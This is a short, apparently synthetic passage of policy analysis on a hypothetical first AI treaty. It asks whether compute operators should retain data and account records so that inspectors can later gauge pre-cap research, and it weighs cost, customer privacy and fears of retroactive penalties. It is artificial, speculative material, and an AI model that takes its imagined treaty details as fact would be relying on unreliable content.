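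The 2027 recordings can show how much research companies did before the cap only if the first treaty required operators to keep the necessary data. Keeping the full data and the account records for several years would cost little compared with the chips, but it would mean storing customers' private conversations. Operators would also fear that inspectors might use old records to accuse them under rules that did not exist at the time. The first treaty could allow inspectors to test old data later only to measure trends, not to impose penalties.
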